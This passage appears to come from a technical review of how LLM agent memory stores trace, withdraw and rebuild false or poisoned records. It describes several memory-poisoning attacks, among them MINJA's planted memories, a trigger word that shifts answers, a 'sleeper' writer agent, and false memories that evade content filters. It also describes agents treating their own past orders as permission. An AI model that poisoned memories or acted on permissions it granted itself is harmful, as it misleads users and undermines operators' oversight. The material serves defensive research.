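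A link counts only if its weight is above a chosen threshold. If a web page is untrusted, MemLineage passes a warning along these links to every record that descends from it, and refuses sensitive actions that rely on a record with a warning. An operator could use the same links to decide which records to withdraw. A lower threshold catches more true descendants but also more unaffected records.

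Long chains make the threshold harder to choose, because one weak link can stop the warning. Ouyang and Hou tested this with a judge that becomes less certain at each step. In a chain of K steps, the last and weakest link has weight 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1).

| Steps in the chain | Weight of the weakest link | Highest tested threshold that kept the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
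| 3 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

For five steps, the paper recommends a threshold of at most 0.10, although under the formula any value below about 0.216 would keep the warning. The recommendation is lower because the experiment tested only 0, 0.10 and 0.30, and 0.10 was the highest of these that worked.

More importantly, the weights came from a script rather than a real judge. The experiment therefore shows how the threshold behaves if confidence falls by 30% at each step, but not whether confidence actually falls that way. Each link connects a record to its direct parent, so a judge might find the fifth link no harder to assess than the first. The paper did not test the attention method.

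Recall can still fall along a chain even if the judge is equally good at every step. If it finds 90% of true links and its errors are independent, the chance that it finds all five links in a chain is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The other 41% would have at least one gap, and everything after the first gap would be a leak unless another path led to it.

By default, MemLineage trusts a record with no link above the threshold, although Ouyang and Hou note that a deployment can reverse this. This default is risky for repair, because a low score for every parent may mean either that the model wrote the record from its own knowledge or that the judge missed a heavily rewritten source. It is safer to mark the parents as unknown and quarantine the record if anything in its original context turns out to be bad.

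### How much damage a missing link does

Zhao and colleagues measured how missing links affect their repair method, MemoRepair, which withdraws every descendant of a bad record. With a complete graph, it left no affected records in use. They then deleted a random share of the links and repeated the test.

| Links missing | Affected records still in use | Later actions that used invalid information | Leak predicted for a chain of 19 links |
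|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 19.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 38.0% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 68.5% | 62.3% |

Losing 1% of the links left almost 18% of the affected records in use. One missing link can hide a whole branch, because the repair never reaches the records beyond it. The last column applies the survival formula to links instead of sources. If a repair could reach each affected record only through an unbroken chain of 19 links, and a share p of all links were missing, it would miss 1 − (1 − p)¹⁹ of those records. The formula uses 19 because that value fits the results well, but the actual graphs may have a different shape.

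Real gaps in the links are unlikely to be random, because an attribution method tends to miss a link when the new text looks least like its source, as r4 looks nothing like r1. Conclusions like r4 can matter more than close copies, because agents act on them. However, a graph built with the sound rule has many overlapping paths, so when one link is missing, a repair can often reach the record through another parent.

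The program that runs the agent can apply both rules. It can log everything in the context as "used" and separately mark the parents that a judge considers influential as "derived from", noting how it obtained each link. It has to log the full list first, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a model's context months later. If the list and the texts still exist, a better judge can redo the attribution. An operator could then quarantine the digest r6 because r1 was in its context, and use the judged links to decide which sentences to check first.

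## How are the bad records found?

Most of the repairs described so far start from a root fault that someone has already identified. If that diagnosis is wrong, even a perfect lineage graph leads to a bad repair. An operator who blames the contract record r5 for the false conclusion r4 would withdraw a true record and leave r1 in use.

The first sign of a bad record is usually a wrong answer or a strange action, which may not look like a memory problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which the effects of poisoned shared memory looked like misalignment, a fault in the model's own goals. An operator who mistakes one for the other might replace the model and keep the bad record. The survey adds that nobody can trace such a failure if the log contains only the final answer.

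### Tracing back from a wrong answer

Suppose a buyer notices the cancelled order a1. The lineage graph leads back from a1 to r4, from r4 to r1 and r5, and from those two to the web page and the contract. The buyer has only two documents to check. But a record can have hundreds of ancestors, as the session summaries of Ameur and colleagues did, so an operator needs a way to rank them.

Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, proposed a ranking for database queries. It uses three definitions:

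- A row is a **counterfactual cause** of an answer if removing that row alone makes the answer disappear.
- A row is an **actual cause** if the answer survives the removal of some set of other rows, called a contingency set, but disappears once the row goes too.
- The **responsibility** of a cause is 1/(1 + k), where k is the size of its smallest contingency set. A row that is not a cause has responsibility 0.

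| Answer | Cause | Smallest contingency set | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| r4, lapsed contract | r1 | empty | 1 |
| r4, lapsed contract | r5 | empty | 1 |
| r3, Leeds no-ship list | r1 | {r2} | 1/2 |
| r3, Leeds no-ship list | r2 | {r1} | 1/2 |

In the paper's example, someone looks up the genres of Tim Burton's films and is surprised to see "Music" and "Musical". The lineage of these two answers contains 137 rows. In the ranking for "Musical", *Sweeney Todd*, the only musical Tim Burton directed, ties with three directors named Burton, each with a responsibility of 1/3. The presence of three directors shows that the query matched only the surname. *Manon Lescaut*, one of three musicals by Humphrey Burton, has a responsibility of only 1/5.

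Responsibility measures how much an answer depends on a row, not whether the row is true. For example, r1 is false and r5 is true, but they have equal responsibility for r4. Repeating a falsehood also lowers the responsibility of each copy. If ten web pages are each enough to support a wrong answer on their own, each has a responsibility of only 1/10.

A second wrong answer can break the tie. If the buyer also finds that the supplier card r7 is wrong, r1 is the only row that could explain both errors, because r4 depends on r1 and r5 while r7 depends on r1 and s1. *Query-Answer Causality in Databases* (Salimi and Bertossi, 2015) studies causes that an operator can remove without losing any other answer. This condition assumes that all the other answers are right. Here it wrongly selects r5, as the smallest view side effect does, so it is useful only if someone has checked the other answers.

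### Finding the faulty step in an agent's memory

An agent can also give a wrong answer when its records are correct, because it failed to retrieve the right one or misread it, and then there is no bad record to withdraw. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, log the inputs and outputs of each operation of a memory system, such as extracting a fact, updating a memory or running a search. They then look for the earliest decisive fault, which is a faulty operation with only correct operations upstream of it. Correcting that operation would have produced the right answer if every later step had worked.

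In Deng and colleagues' method, an agent starts from the original messages that best match the question and its correct answer, rather than from the wrong answer. It follows those messages forward through the graph and checks each operation. A variant searches the log by keyword instead. They tested both versions on 160 failures from four memory systems, which they had labelled by hand.

| Method, using GPT-5.4 | Faulty operation found, all systems | Mem0 | EverMemOS | Tokens per failure |
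|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log all at once | 19% | 5% | 18% | 1.2 million |
| Follow the graph | 38% | 59% | 8% | 1.9 million |
| Search the log by keyword | 46% | 55% | 35% | 0.3 million |

Following the graph worked best on Mem0, where faults more often arose while the system was extracting or updating memories, which are the faults that leave bad records behind. Keyword search did better when retrieval or the final answer was at fault. Newer models may do better than GPT-5.4, but a method that misses more than half of the faults can only suggest where a person should look. It also needs the correct answer, so someone must already have noticed the error and found that answer.

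A diagnosis can also help prevent new errors. When Deng and colleagues used their diagnosis to choose which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, Mem0's score on a memory benchmark rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Rewriting prompts without a diagnosis lowered the score to 44.7%.

A faulty write is easier to find with an independent record of the truth. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studies how agents' memories come to include permissions nobody gave, such as when an agent reads its own past order as approval to place more. The researchers compare each saved version of the memory with a ledger of real permissions. They trace the error to the first version with a false permission that remains through the final version. The manufacturer could likewise compare old versions of Norda's card with the official register, then look up which run wrote the first wrong version.

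### Selecting by writer, run, source or time

Sometimes an operator knows what went wrong but not which records it affected. The provenance fields can then produce a list of suspects.

| Selection | What it catches besides r1 |
|---|---|
| Everything from the false web page | Any true statements taken from the same page |
| Everything from run 17 | Correct notes on other suppliers |
| Everything by the same agent | Correct notes from all its other runs |
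| Everything written on Monday | Unrelated work by people and other agents |

Withdrawing everything on such a list, like undoing a whole batch of edits, makes sense only if the whole group has the same fault. An operator can check a random sample first. If 5% of a run's notes are bad, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one bad note, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. Finding none would suggest that the rate is below 5%, but not that it is zero.

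Some systems continuously score the agents that write to them. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each agent a trust score that rises with consistent writes and falls with contradictory ones, and blocks agents whose score is below 0.3. In a simulation with 200 operations per agent, an agent that wrote bad content throughout ended with a score of 0.048, while well-behaved agents averaged 0.946. A "sleeper" agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then began to contradict established facts. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249.

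If every bad write added the same amount of negative evidence, the system would have blocked the agent only after about 77 of its 100 bad writes, when its score fell below 0.3. SuperLocalMemory also stores the writer's score with each record, so the first bad records would have a score of about 0.9. An operator should therefore look back to when the agent's score started to fall, not just to when the system blocked it. Withdrawing everything the agent wrote would remove 100 good records along with the bad ones.

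The simulation also made detection easy, because the bad writes contradicted known facts. If the store held nothing else about Norda, r1 would contradict nothing and would not lower its writer's score. The scores are reliable only if an agent cannot write under another agent's name.

### Screening content and ranking by source

Another option is to screen each record's text for signs of an attack. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company builds. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short chat exchanges containing a false answer. In one, a user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store but cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

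Aegis's content filter caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false memories. These memories contained no instructions, and nothing in their wording distinguished them from true ones. Likewise, a filter could recognise "Norda has closed" as false only by checking it against something outside the text.

Aegis also ranks search results partly by source. Each result's score is a weighted sum of its similarity to the question and the trust in its source, plus some smaller terms. Trust is 0 for untrusted sources such as web pages and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted memory therefore still ranks above one from the user's conversations if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × (trust weight) / (similarity weight).

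With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this limit is 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions and had a similarity lead of 0.32, which was above the limit, so the ranking made almost no difference. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the limit to 0.544.

| Contents of the store | Correct answers without source ranking | Default weights | Higher trust weight |
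|---|---|---|---|
| False memories, the only untrusted ones | 30% | 32% | 48% |
| False memories, plus many harmless untrusted ones | 32% | not tested | 70% |
| No false memories, but the true evidence is untrusted | 86% | not tested | 4% |

The 70% makes the ranking look better than it is, because the ranking also hid harmless memories that would have distracted the model. The last row shows that the search found the needed evidence for 99% of the questions without source ranking, but for none with the higher trust weight. The manufacturer would have the same problem if an agent read the official register online. Both r1 and r2 would then come from untrusted sources, so the ranking could hide the correction, r2, along with the error, r1.

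The label is not much better for selecting records to withdraw. In the store with many harmless untrusted memories, these outnumbered the false ones by about 16 to 1. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of search results that untrusted memories can fill, instead of lowering their scores, but has not yet tested this.

### Removing a record and running the task again

Removing one input and running the model again can also help to find the memory behind a harmful action. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, combine this test with a search for records that don't fit the rest of the store:

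1. Collect cases of harmful behaviour, with the request, the output and the memories that the agent retrieved.
2. Remove one retrieved memory at a time and run the request again. The memory's influence score is the resulting fall in harm, added up over all cases.
3. Compare every memory with similar ones, using a small model that recognises contradictions. The anomaly score is higher for memories that contradict close neighbours.
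4. Put both scores on the same scale, add 0.6 times the influence score to 0.4 times the anomaly score, and delete the memories with the highest totals.

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit on MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user plants bad memories just by making requests. In a multiple-choice task, the planted memories made the agent shift the answer letter whenever a question contained the word "food". In a simulated online shop, planted memories led an agent looking for a toothbrush to buy a product from the brand DenTek. The table gives the attack's success rate across three models.

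| | Questions, 20% of memories poisoned | Shopping, 15% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 50–70% | 80–83% |
| Influence score only | 28–34% | 46–48% |
| Anomaly score only | 32–49% | 45–50% |
| Both, influence weight 0.4 | 24–34% | 29–36% |
| Both, influence weight 0.6 | 0–10% | 0% |
| Both, influence weight 0.8 | 19–29% | 31–40% |

Deleting the same number of memories at random made almost no difference, so the scores do identify harmful records. But the attack nearly disappeared only at a weight of 0.6, and an operator with a different store would not know the best weight in advance. The success rate also doesn't show how many good memories the audit deleted.

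MemAudit stops working when bad memories become common.

| Share of memories poisoned | Attack success after the audit, questions | Attack success after the audit, shopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | not tested | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | not tested |
| 24% | not tested | 80–87% |
| 25% | 40–70% | not tested |
| 50% | 90–100% | not tested |
| 63% | not tested | 97–100% |

(With 20% of memories poisoned, the paper reports 10% for one model, DeepSeek, in its main test on questions and 0% in this one.) The limit therefore lies between 20% and 25% for questions and between 15% and 24% for shopping.

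The influence and anomaly scores both fail because the bad memories support each other. Removing one memory at a time finds only counterfactual causes, so two poisoned memories that are each enough to mislead the agent both get an influence score of zero, even though each has a responsibility of 1/2. In the shopping task, the system also searches again after each removal, so it can retrieve another poisoned memory in place of the removed one. The anomaly score weakens because memories that agree with each other no longer look unusual. For heavily poisoned stores, Tan and colleagues suggest a rollback or a much broader clean-up.

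Influence tests also tend to find the record that the agent used, not the root fault. If an agent cancelled the order after reading only r4, removing r1 and repeating the task would change nothing while r4 was still in the store. The test would identify r4, and the operator would then need the lineage graph to trace it back to r1.

### When most records on a topic are false

False records can make up most of a store without an attacker. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents answer a question from eight randomly chosen records, add the answer to the store, and repeat this 150 times. They did 220 such runs, each starting with nine false records out of ten. In 173 runs, more than half of the final records were false, with an average of 95%. In 39 runs, the false share fell below a third. The agents wrote their false answers in good faith, so a detector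 of planted content would have found nothing.

Checking for consistency made the problem worse in these stores. A rule that accepted only answers matching the majority left about 99% of the records false for every model, because it rejected the corrections. The same rule helped or did no harm when only one of the first ten records was false. Marking each record's source helped only when the mark helped predict whether the record was true.

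Asking the same question several times can reveal a topic where most records are false. In stores where 90% of the records were false, a single answer was right only 13–23% of the time. When Chen and colleagues asked each question eight times, drawing new records each time, the answers disagreed for 63–75% of the questions. An ordinary similarity search would not reveal this disagreement, since in a separate check it returned the same eight records every time. An operator should therefore pick records at random for this test, then check any disputed fact against an outside source.

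Early checks are more useful than late ones. Chen and colleagues added 15 true records to stores that started out 90% false. Adding them at the start left 20% of runs with mostly false records, compared with 40% when they were added at the end and 47% when none were added. An operator who has time for only a few checks should make them while a topic is new and has few records.

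## How are derived records withdrawn and rebuilt?

Once an operator confirms that r1 is false, four other records are in doubt: the shipping instruction r3, the lapsed contract r4, the digest r6 and the supplier card r7. Withdrawing them is easy if the store has recorded their parents. Rebuilding the useful ones is harder, because a model may have to write them again and can make new mistakes.

MemoRepair, which Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, covers both parts of the job. A repair begins when someone deletes a source record, corrects it, or reports that an outside tool has changed and that stored instructions for using it no longer work. The method then takes six steps:

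1. Compute the lineage closure of the root faults. Only links that record derivation count, not links between records on similar topics.
2. Withdraw the whole closure.
3. Assign a repair mode to each descendant.
4. Choose which descendants are worth rebuilding.
5. Build the replacements in order, parents first. The permitted inputs are records outside the closure, corrected versions of the root faults, and replacements from earlier in this step.
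6. Check each replacement, and republish it only if it passes and all the replacements it needed have passed too.

### The four repair modes

| Mode | Suitable records | Check before republishing |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | Records that a program can reproduce exactly | A rerun gives a consistent result |
| Regenerate | Summaries, written instructions and tool procedures, if enough support remains | The format is right and past tasks still work; tool procedures also get a trial run in isolation |
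| Adjust model weights | Skills that a model learned by training on stored examples | The model has lost the withdrawn examples and kept the others |
| Remove | Everything else | None, because the record stays withdrawn |

If the operator deletes r1 without replacing it, a model can write the shipping instruction r3 again from r2. The lapsed contract r4 has to stay withdrawn because it has no independent support. The supplier card r7 also stays withdrawn, because the query that produces it requires a status for Norda and none is recorded any more. If the operator instead replaces r1 with "Norda is trading", the query can produce a new card with the right status and phone number.

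MemoRepair can restore the digest r6 only if the model can write it without r4. It does not rebuild a record whose repair requires a replacement for another record that cannot be repaired. It also does not rebuild records whose repairs depend on each other in a cycle, so the notes n1 and n2, which cited each other, would stay withdrawn.

Withdrawing a record does not change what a model has already learned from it, so trained skills need a separate repair. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a model that others had trained to use tools.

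| Repair | Later actions that used invalid information | Suppression of the withdrawn examples in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Store only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

The third row has a score of 0% for later actions even though the model kept most of what it had learned from the withdrawn examples. The first measure therefore seems to count only invalid records in the store, not the influence of the weights. Even full retraining, which took 8.4 times as much computation as the method in the table, raised suppression only to 91.8%.

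### Choosing what to rebuild

Rebuilding takes model calls and computing time, and some records are not worth it. MemoRepair gives each candidate i a value wᵢ and a cost cᵢ, and sets xᵢ to 1 if it will rebuild the record and to 0 if it won't. It then chooses the selection that maximises

Σ wᵢxᵢ − λ Σ cᵢxᵢ

where λ is the amount of value that must justify each unit of cost. Impossible repairs must have xᵢ = 0. The other condition, predecessor closure, is that xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever the repair of i needs a replacement for j.

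Take three records with λ = 0.5:

| Record | Value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 1 | 4 | 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 |
| Profile B, which needs A | 4 | 2 | 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3 |
| Procedure C | 1 | 8 | 1 − 0.5 × 8 = −3 |

Rebuilding A alone is not worthwhile, but B depends on it, and rebuilding both has a net value of 2. Adding C would reduce the total to −1, so the best choice is to rebuild A and B and leave C withdrawn. A method that evaluated each record separately would reject A and therefore lose B.

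Three records allow only eight selections, but 50 records allow more than a million billion. Zhao and colleagues avoid trying them all by turning the choice into a minimum-cut problem. Imagine a network of one-way pipes between a start S and an end T, with the records in between. A cut divides the network into S's side and T's side, and it costs as much as the total capacity of the pipes that lead from S's side to T's side. The records on S's side are the ones to rebuild. The pipes are as follows:

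- A pipe runs from S to each record with a positive net value, with that value as its capacity. Leaving the record out means cutting this pipe.
- A pipe runs from each record with a negative net value to T, with the size of the loss as its capacity. Rebuilding the record means cutting this pipe.
- A pipe of unlimited capacity runs from each record to every record it needs. B therefore cannot be on S's side unless A is there too.

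| Records to rebuild | Pipes to cut | Cost of the cut | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | S to B | 3 | 0 |
| B | B to A | unlimited | not allowed |
| A and B | A to T | 1 | 2 |
| A, B and C | A to T, C to T | 4 | −1 |

For every allowed selection, the capacity of the cut equals 3 minus the selection's net value, where 3 is the sum of all the positive net values. The minimum cut therefore gives the best selection, and standard algorithms find it quickly even in large networks. This no longer works if the operator sets a fixed budget instead of λ, because the choice becomes a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

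In this example, A and B together are worth rebuilding if λ is below 5/6, but C only if λ is below 1/8. Zhao and colleagues used λ = 0.3 because, on one of their two benchmarks, each unit of resources beyond the amount used at that setting recovered far fewer records.

The formula also assumes that every selected repair succeeds. Suppose A has a 50% chance of passing its checks, B always passes, and the system attempts B only if A passes. The expected value is then 0.5 × (1 + 4) = 2.5, and the expected cost is 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. At λ = 0.5, the expected gain is 0 instead of 2.

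### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on ToolBench, which contains records of models using web services, and MemoryArena, which has long tasks spread over several sessions. They compared it with exhaustive repair, which attempts every possible rebuild.

| Benchmark and event | Republished by exhaustive repair | Republished by MemoRepair | MemoRepair's cost (exhaustive = 1) |
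|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, tool change | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, tool change | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.64 |

MemoRepair made 91.1–94.3% of the replacements that exhaustive repair made, at 57–76% of the cost. A simpler method that picked records by their ratio of value to cost republished fewer records at a higher cost in all six tests, so choosing records by minimum cut helps.

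But even exhaustive repair restored few records after deletions. The percentages also leave out descendants that MemoRepair had marked for removal, so the share of all withdrawn records that returned may be lower still. In MemoryArena, many records could be recomputed only from the deleted parent. Repair worked much better after corrections because they supply a replacement for the parent. An operator who finds a false record should therefore replace it with the true fact where possible, rather than just delete it.

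No affected record stayed in use after MemoRepair's repairs. In six memory systems without this kind of repair (Mem0, Zep/Graphiti, MemR³, A-MEM, O-Mem and TierMem), 69.8–94.3% of affected records did. MemoRepair's result follows from its design, because step 2 withdraws every descendant in the graph and the test graphs were complete. Removing the closure without rebuilding anything also left no affected record in use. When links are missing, some affected records stay in use, as described earlier, and *Always-On Agents* warns that a system may already have destroyed the links when it condensed old records into summaries.

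Two other studies also found no leaks when they dealt with every derived copy. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) told an agent a secret code, let the memory system build a summary, and then deleted the original message. A single direct question still recovered the code in about two thirds of cases. After the system removed each affected summary and rebuilt it from the remaining messages, no question recovered the code. The researchers call this an idealised upper bound, because the test system had recorded every source.

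In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote the summaries. Deleting only the original left the secret recoverable in about 20% of cases. Rewriting the summary, deleting it and blacking out the secret each reduced this to zero, so the choice between them should depend on how much good information each one keeps. Blacking out was easy here because the secret was a unique string of characters. It would not help with a conclusion such as r4.

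Withdrawing derived records without rebuilding them can also change how an agent behaves. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect within single agent sessions, which contained summaries and plans as well as conversation. They scored how much an agent's next tool call differed from that of an agent that had never seen the withdrawn information, with 0 meaning no difference. The score averaged 0.37 with no repair. Withdrawing all descendants stopped the leaks but lowered the average only to 0.22, because the agent was missing summaries and plans that it would otherwise have had. The score fell to 0 only when the system replayed the later steps without the withdrawn information.

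MemoRepair improves on plain withdrawal by only 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points on the paper's own measure of task performance. That measure is a formula based on how many of the records used in a task are missing or outdated. The paper did not test agents on the tasks with and without the rebuilt records, so the practical benefit could be larger or smaller.

### Why withdraw before repairing?

Without step 2, every affected record would stay in use until its replacement was ready. An agent could cancel another order because of r4, or write a new note based on it. That note would not be in the closure MemoRepair had already computed, so the repair would not cover it.

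An agent may also read r4 just before it is withdrawn and write its note just afterwards. The store therefore needs to check a new record's parents when it saves the record. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes such a check. If a source document changes after a model reads it but before the system saves the resulting claims, the system rejects the claims as out of date.

Withdrawing records first makes good ones unavailable during the repair. For example, the instruction r3 is true, but while it is withdrawn, someone could send a shipment to the closed Leeds branch. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, withdrawing first also nearly doubled the repair time. Repairs took another 86% longer when several overlapped, although there were still no leaks. These delays matter little for a weekly digest, but a store that agents consult all day may need its urgent records restored first.

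Kumiho, a memory system that the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes, has a simple form of quarantine. It keeps every version permanently and marks the current one with movable tags. Normal searches skip versions without a current tag, but an auditor can still request them.

Another option is to withdraw less. StateGraph, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, keeps a record in use if it still has independent support. For each link, a model has to judge whether the later record would still hold without the earlier one. The system then treats the later record as follows:

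| Without the earlier record, the later one | Other support remains | No other support remains |
|---|---|---|
| would fail | keep it | mark it as outdated or in need of recomputing |
| might still hold | keep it | mark it as uncertain |
| would be unaffected | keep it | keep it |

StateGraph would keep r3 in use throughout, while MemoRepair would withdraw it and then rebuild it from r2. StateGraph can leave a false record in use if the model judges wrongly. On 50 test cases that the researchers wrote themselves, StateGraph identified affected records better than their version of an earlier system, CUPMem. On a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms, it led by 6.9 points for direct descendants and 26 points for records at least three steps away. Fifty cases are too few to show how often StateGraph would fail in a real store.

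A third policy, early cutoff, rebuilds the direct children of a corrected record first and goes further only if a child has changed. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tests it alongside a version of MemoRepair that the researchers wrote themselves because Zhao and colleagues had not released their code. Like Retro's comparison of old and new inputs, early cutoff saves work when a correction makes no difference but can spread the repair because of mere rewording. Later descendants also stay in use until the repair reaches them.

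### Can a model write the record correctly?

Regenerating a record only helps if the new version is right. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic records of a person's life, including emails, meetings and tasks. Some derived records were simple facts, such as a friend's employer. Others applied a rule to many records. For example, "important contacts" might mean everyone with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in recent days.

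For records based on such rules, four open-weight models gave the correct new value at most 25% of the time after a change, while exact recomputation was right at least 91% of the time. In one test, the person changed the rule itself. A memory system that did not respond to the change had 7.5% of the affected values right, compared with 6.7% for a system that detected nearly every change and used its model to generate new values. Withdrawing and regenerating these records would only have replaced old errors with new ones.

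Stronger models do better if they are given enough of the data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 50.0% of the time when given only a selection of the records, and 91.8% when given all the relevant ones as structured data. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was right only 7.1% of the time, even with all the relevant records.

A model can also write a program that applies the rule, and the store can then run it on its records. This closed most of the gap between Qwen3.5-9B's own answers and exact recomputation. After deletions, the programs made a different kind of mistake, often returning a value from a deleted record. A repair system should therefore check that every input still exists before running the program.

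The old list of parents isn't always enough for a rebuild either. When a memory system monitored only the records its model had cited, it missed 16.9% of the changed values after ordinary updates, mostly because new records had become relevant. If a second supplier had closed since Monday, rebuilding the digest from r6's remaining parents would omit that closure.

### Checking the replacements

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of checking a replacement. They report the false-pass rate, meaning how often bad replacements got through.

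| Check | False-pass rate |
|---|---|
| Format only | 88.6% |
| Performance on past tasks only | 29.8% |
| All checks together | 0% |

Checking a new digest's format catches few errors, because the digest could have every heading in the right place and still contain the false statement that Norda had closed. Testing it on past tasks is better, but catches only errors in facts that those tasks depend on. The 0% applies to the errors in this experiment. Zhao and colleagues concede that a replacement can pass all the checks and still be wrong in a situation the checks do not cover.

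Searching the new text for the old claim is also unreliable. In another of Yao and colleagues' tests, an agent had to choose between two similar providers after a user withdrew an earlier wish to avoid one of them. One repair method removed the wish wherever its exact wording appeared and rebuilt the session from the edited text, but it missed a paraphrase in the model's own notes. The agent never mentioned the wish again, but it still avoided the provider in all the trials. An agent that had never known of the wish avoided that provider in 32% of trials, as did an agent repaired by replay.

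The test can also miss a leak. With one answer format, Saleh and colleagues' scoring program checked the wrong field and recorded no recovered secrets for two models, although the secret appeared in 77 and 78 of their 104 replies.

For the Norda digest, a better check would be to ask an agent questions whose answers depend on the false claim, such as whether contract C12 is in force or whether it can order from Norda. The check should also include questions about the other suppliers, since a model that rewrites the digest could drop or change correct facts.

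### Checking before the write and restoring the whole state

*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is instead designed to stop bad updates before they enter the memory, and it restores the complete earlier state if a write goes wrong. Unlike the similarly named MemTX, it does not handle actions outside the store.

MemTxn requires each proposed update to include a quotation from its source. It accepts the update only if the quotation appears in the source and contains every significant word of the new value in the same order. In a test with updates from 12 held-out items, it accepted all 60 supported updates and rejected all 179 altered ones. Four other rules, including word overlap and a model's judgement, wrongly accepted between 49 and 179 of the altered updates.

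The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made the bad updates by inserting a negation, swapping in words from elsewhere or changing the word order, all of which break the rule. A value that leaves out words from its source can still pass. For example, the value "closed" passes if the source says "Norda has not closed" or "Norda's Leeds branch has closed". MemTxn would also accept r1, because the rule only tests whether a record matches its source, and the false web page does say that Norda has closed. It would probably reject r4, but also many correct conclusions, because a conclusion often uses words that none of its sources contain.

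When accepted records conflict, MemTxn shows the agent the newest one. The benchmark for this feature always counts the latest statement as correct, even when it is false, such as a statement that the French director Cédric Klapisch is a citizen of Malaysia. MemTxn answered the benchmark's questions much better than ordinary similarity search did. In the Norda store, however, the same rule would favour the false page over the register if another agent read the page again on Wednesday.

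The recovery part works like a small backup around each update:

1. Before the write, MemTxn saves a list of which version of every record is current.
2. After the write, it closes and reopens the database, to see what was really stored.
3. If an outside detector reports a fault, it restores the whole saved list and checks the result after reopening the database again.

One update can change several entries in the database, so undoing only the intended entry may leave a mixture of old and new data. In the hardest test, with 64 current records and 16 affected entries, MemTxn restored the correct state in all 272 runs. Undoing a single entry failed in all 136 runs where the fault had left a write half finished or the event log out of sync. The tests did not cover simultaneous writes, repeated faults or damage to the saved list.

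This works well for a technical fault that someone notices at once, because there are no later changes to lose. For r1, which nobody questions until Friday, it has the same drawback as restoring a backup. The same method could also help a MemoRepair-style repair recover from its own failures. If the system crashed after republishing the supplier card but before finishing the digest, it could return to the state just after the withdrawal, with all the affected records still out of use, and restart the rebuild.

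## How are an agent's answers and outside actions repaired?

Withdrawing r4 stops agents from reading it but doesn't correct what an agent has already said or done. Suppose a buyer asked on Thursday whether the manufacturer could still order under contract C12. An agent read r1 and r5, concluded that the contract had lapsed and recommended another supplier. The buyer now needs a new answer, which a repair system can produce by rerunning part of the agent's work. The manufacturer also needs its cancelled order reinstated, which depends on Norda.

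### Replaying the steps behind an answer

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, extend the lineage graph from records to the agent's own work. Their method, dependency-guided rollback repair, starts from a failed session, the memory store and a list of faulty memories that someone has already identified. It has five steps:

1. Build the graph. Its nodes are the user's messages, the memories and everything the agent did, such as reading a memory, making a claim, planning, calling a tool or answering. Each edge has a type, such as "cites", "supports" or "produces", and comes from identifiers that the software saved during the session.
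2. Follow the graph forward from the fault. If a step in the session wrote the faulty memory, start from that step. Ignore edges that only show the order of events, because later work may be unrelated.
3. Look for independent support. Keep an affected claim, plan or answer if at least one of its direct sources is unaffected. The user's message doesn't count here, since a question isn't evidence. Keep an affected derived memory if any path leads back from it to an unaffected source.
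4. Apply fixed rules. Delete the faulty memories, quarantine some of the unsupported derived ones and mark unsupported steps as invalid. Select for replay the invalid steps that could have influenced the final answer, plus the step that wrote the faulty memory.
5. Replay the selected steps in their original order on the repaired store. The agent reuses the results of unaffected steps, but calls a tool again if the old result is invalid.

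Like Retro and Warp, this method reruns only part of the past work. Sometimes the agent's answer can't be corrected without rerunning the right tool call. In one test, a false memory listed StoreC's price for a product as $88.67, so the agent recommended StoreB at $66.95. The repair deleted the memory and called the price tool again, which returned $63.99 for StoreC, and the agent changed its recommendation. None of the six comparison methods got this case right, although one also deleted the false memory.

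### How many repairs lasted?

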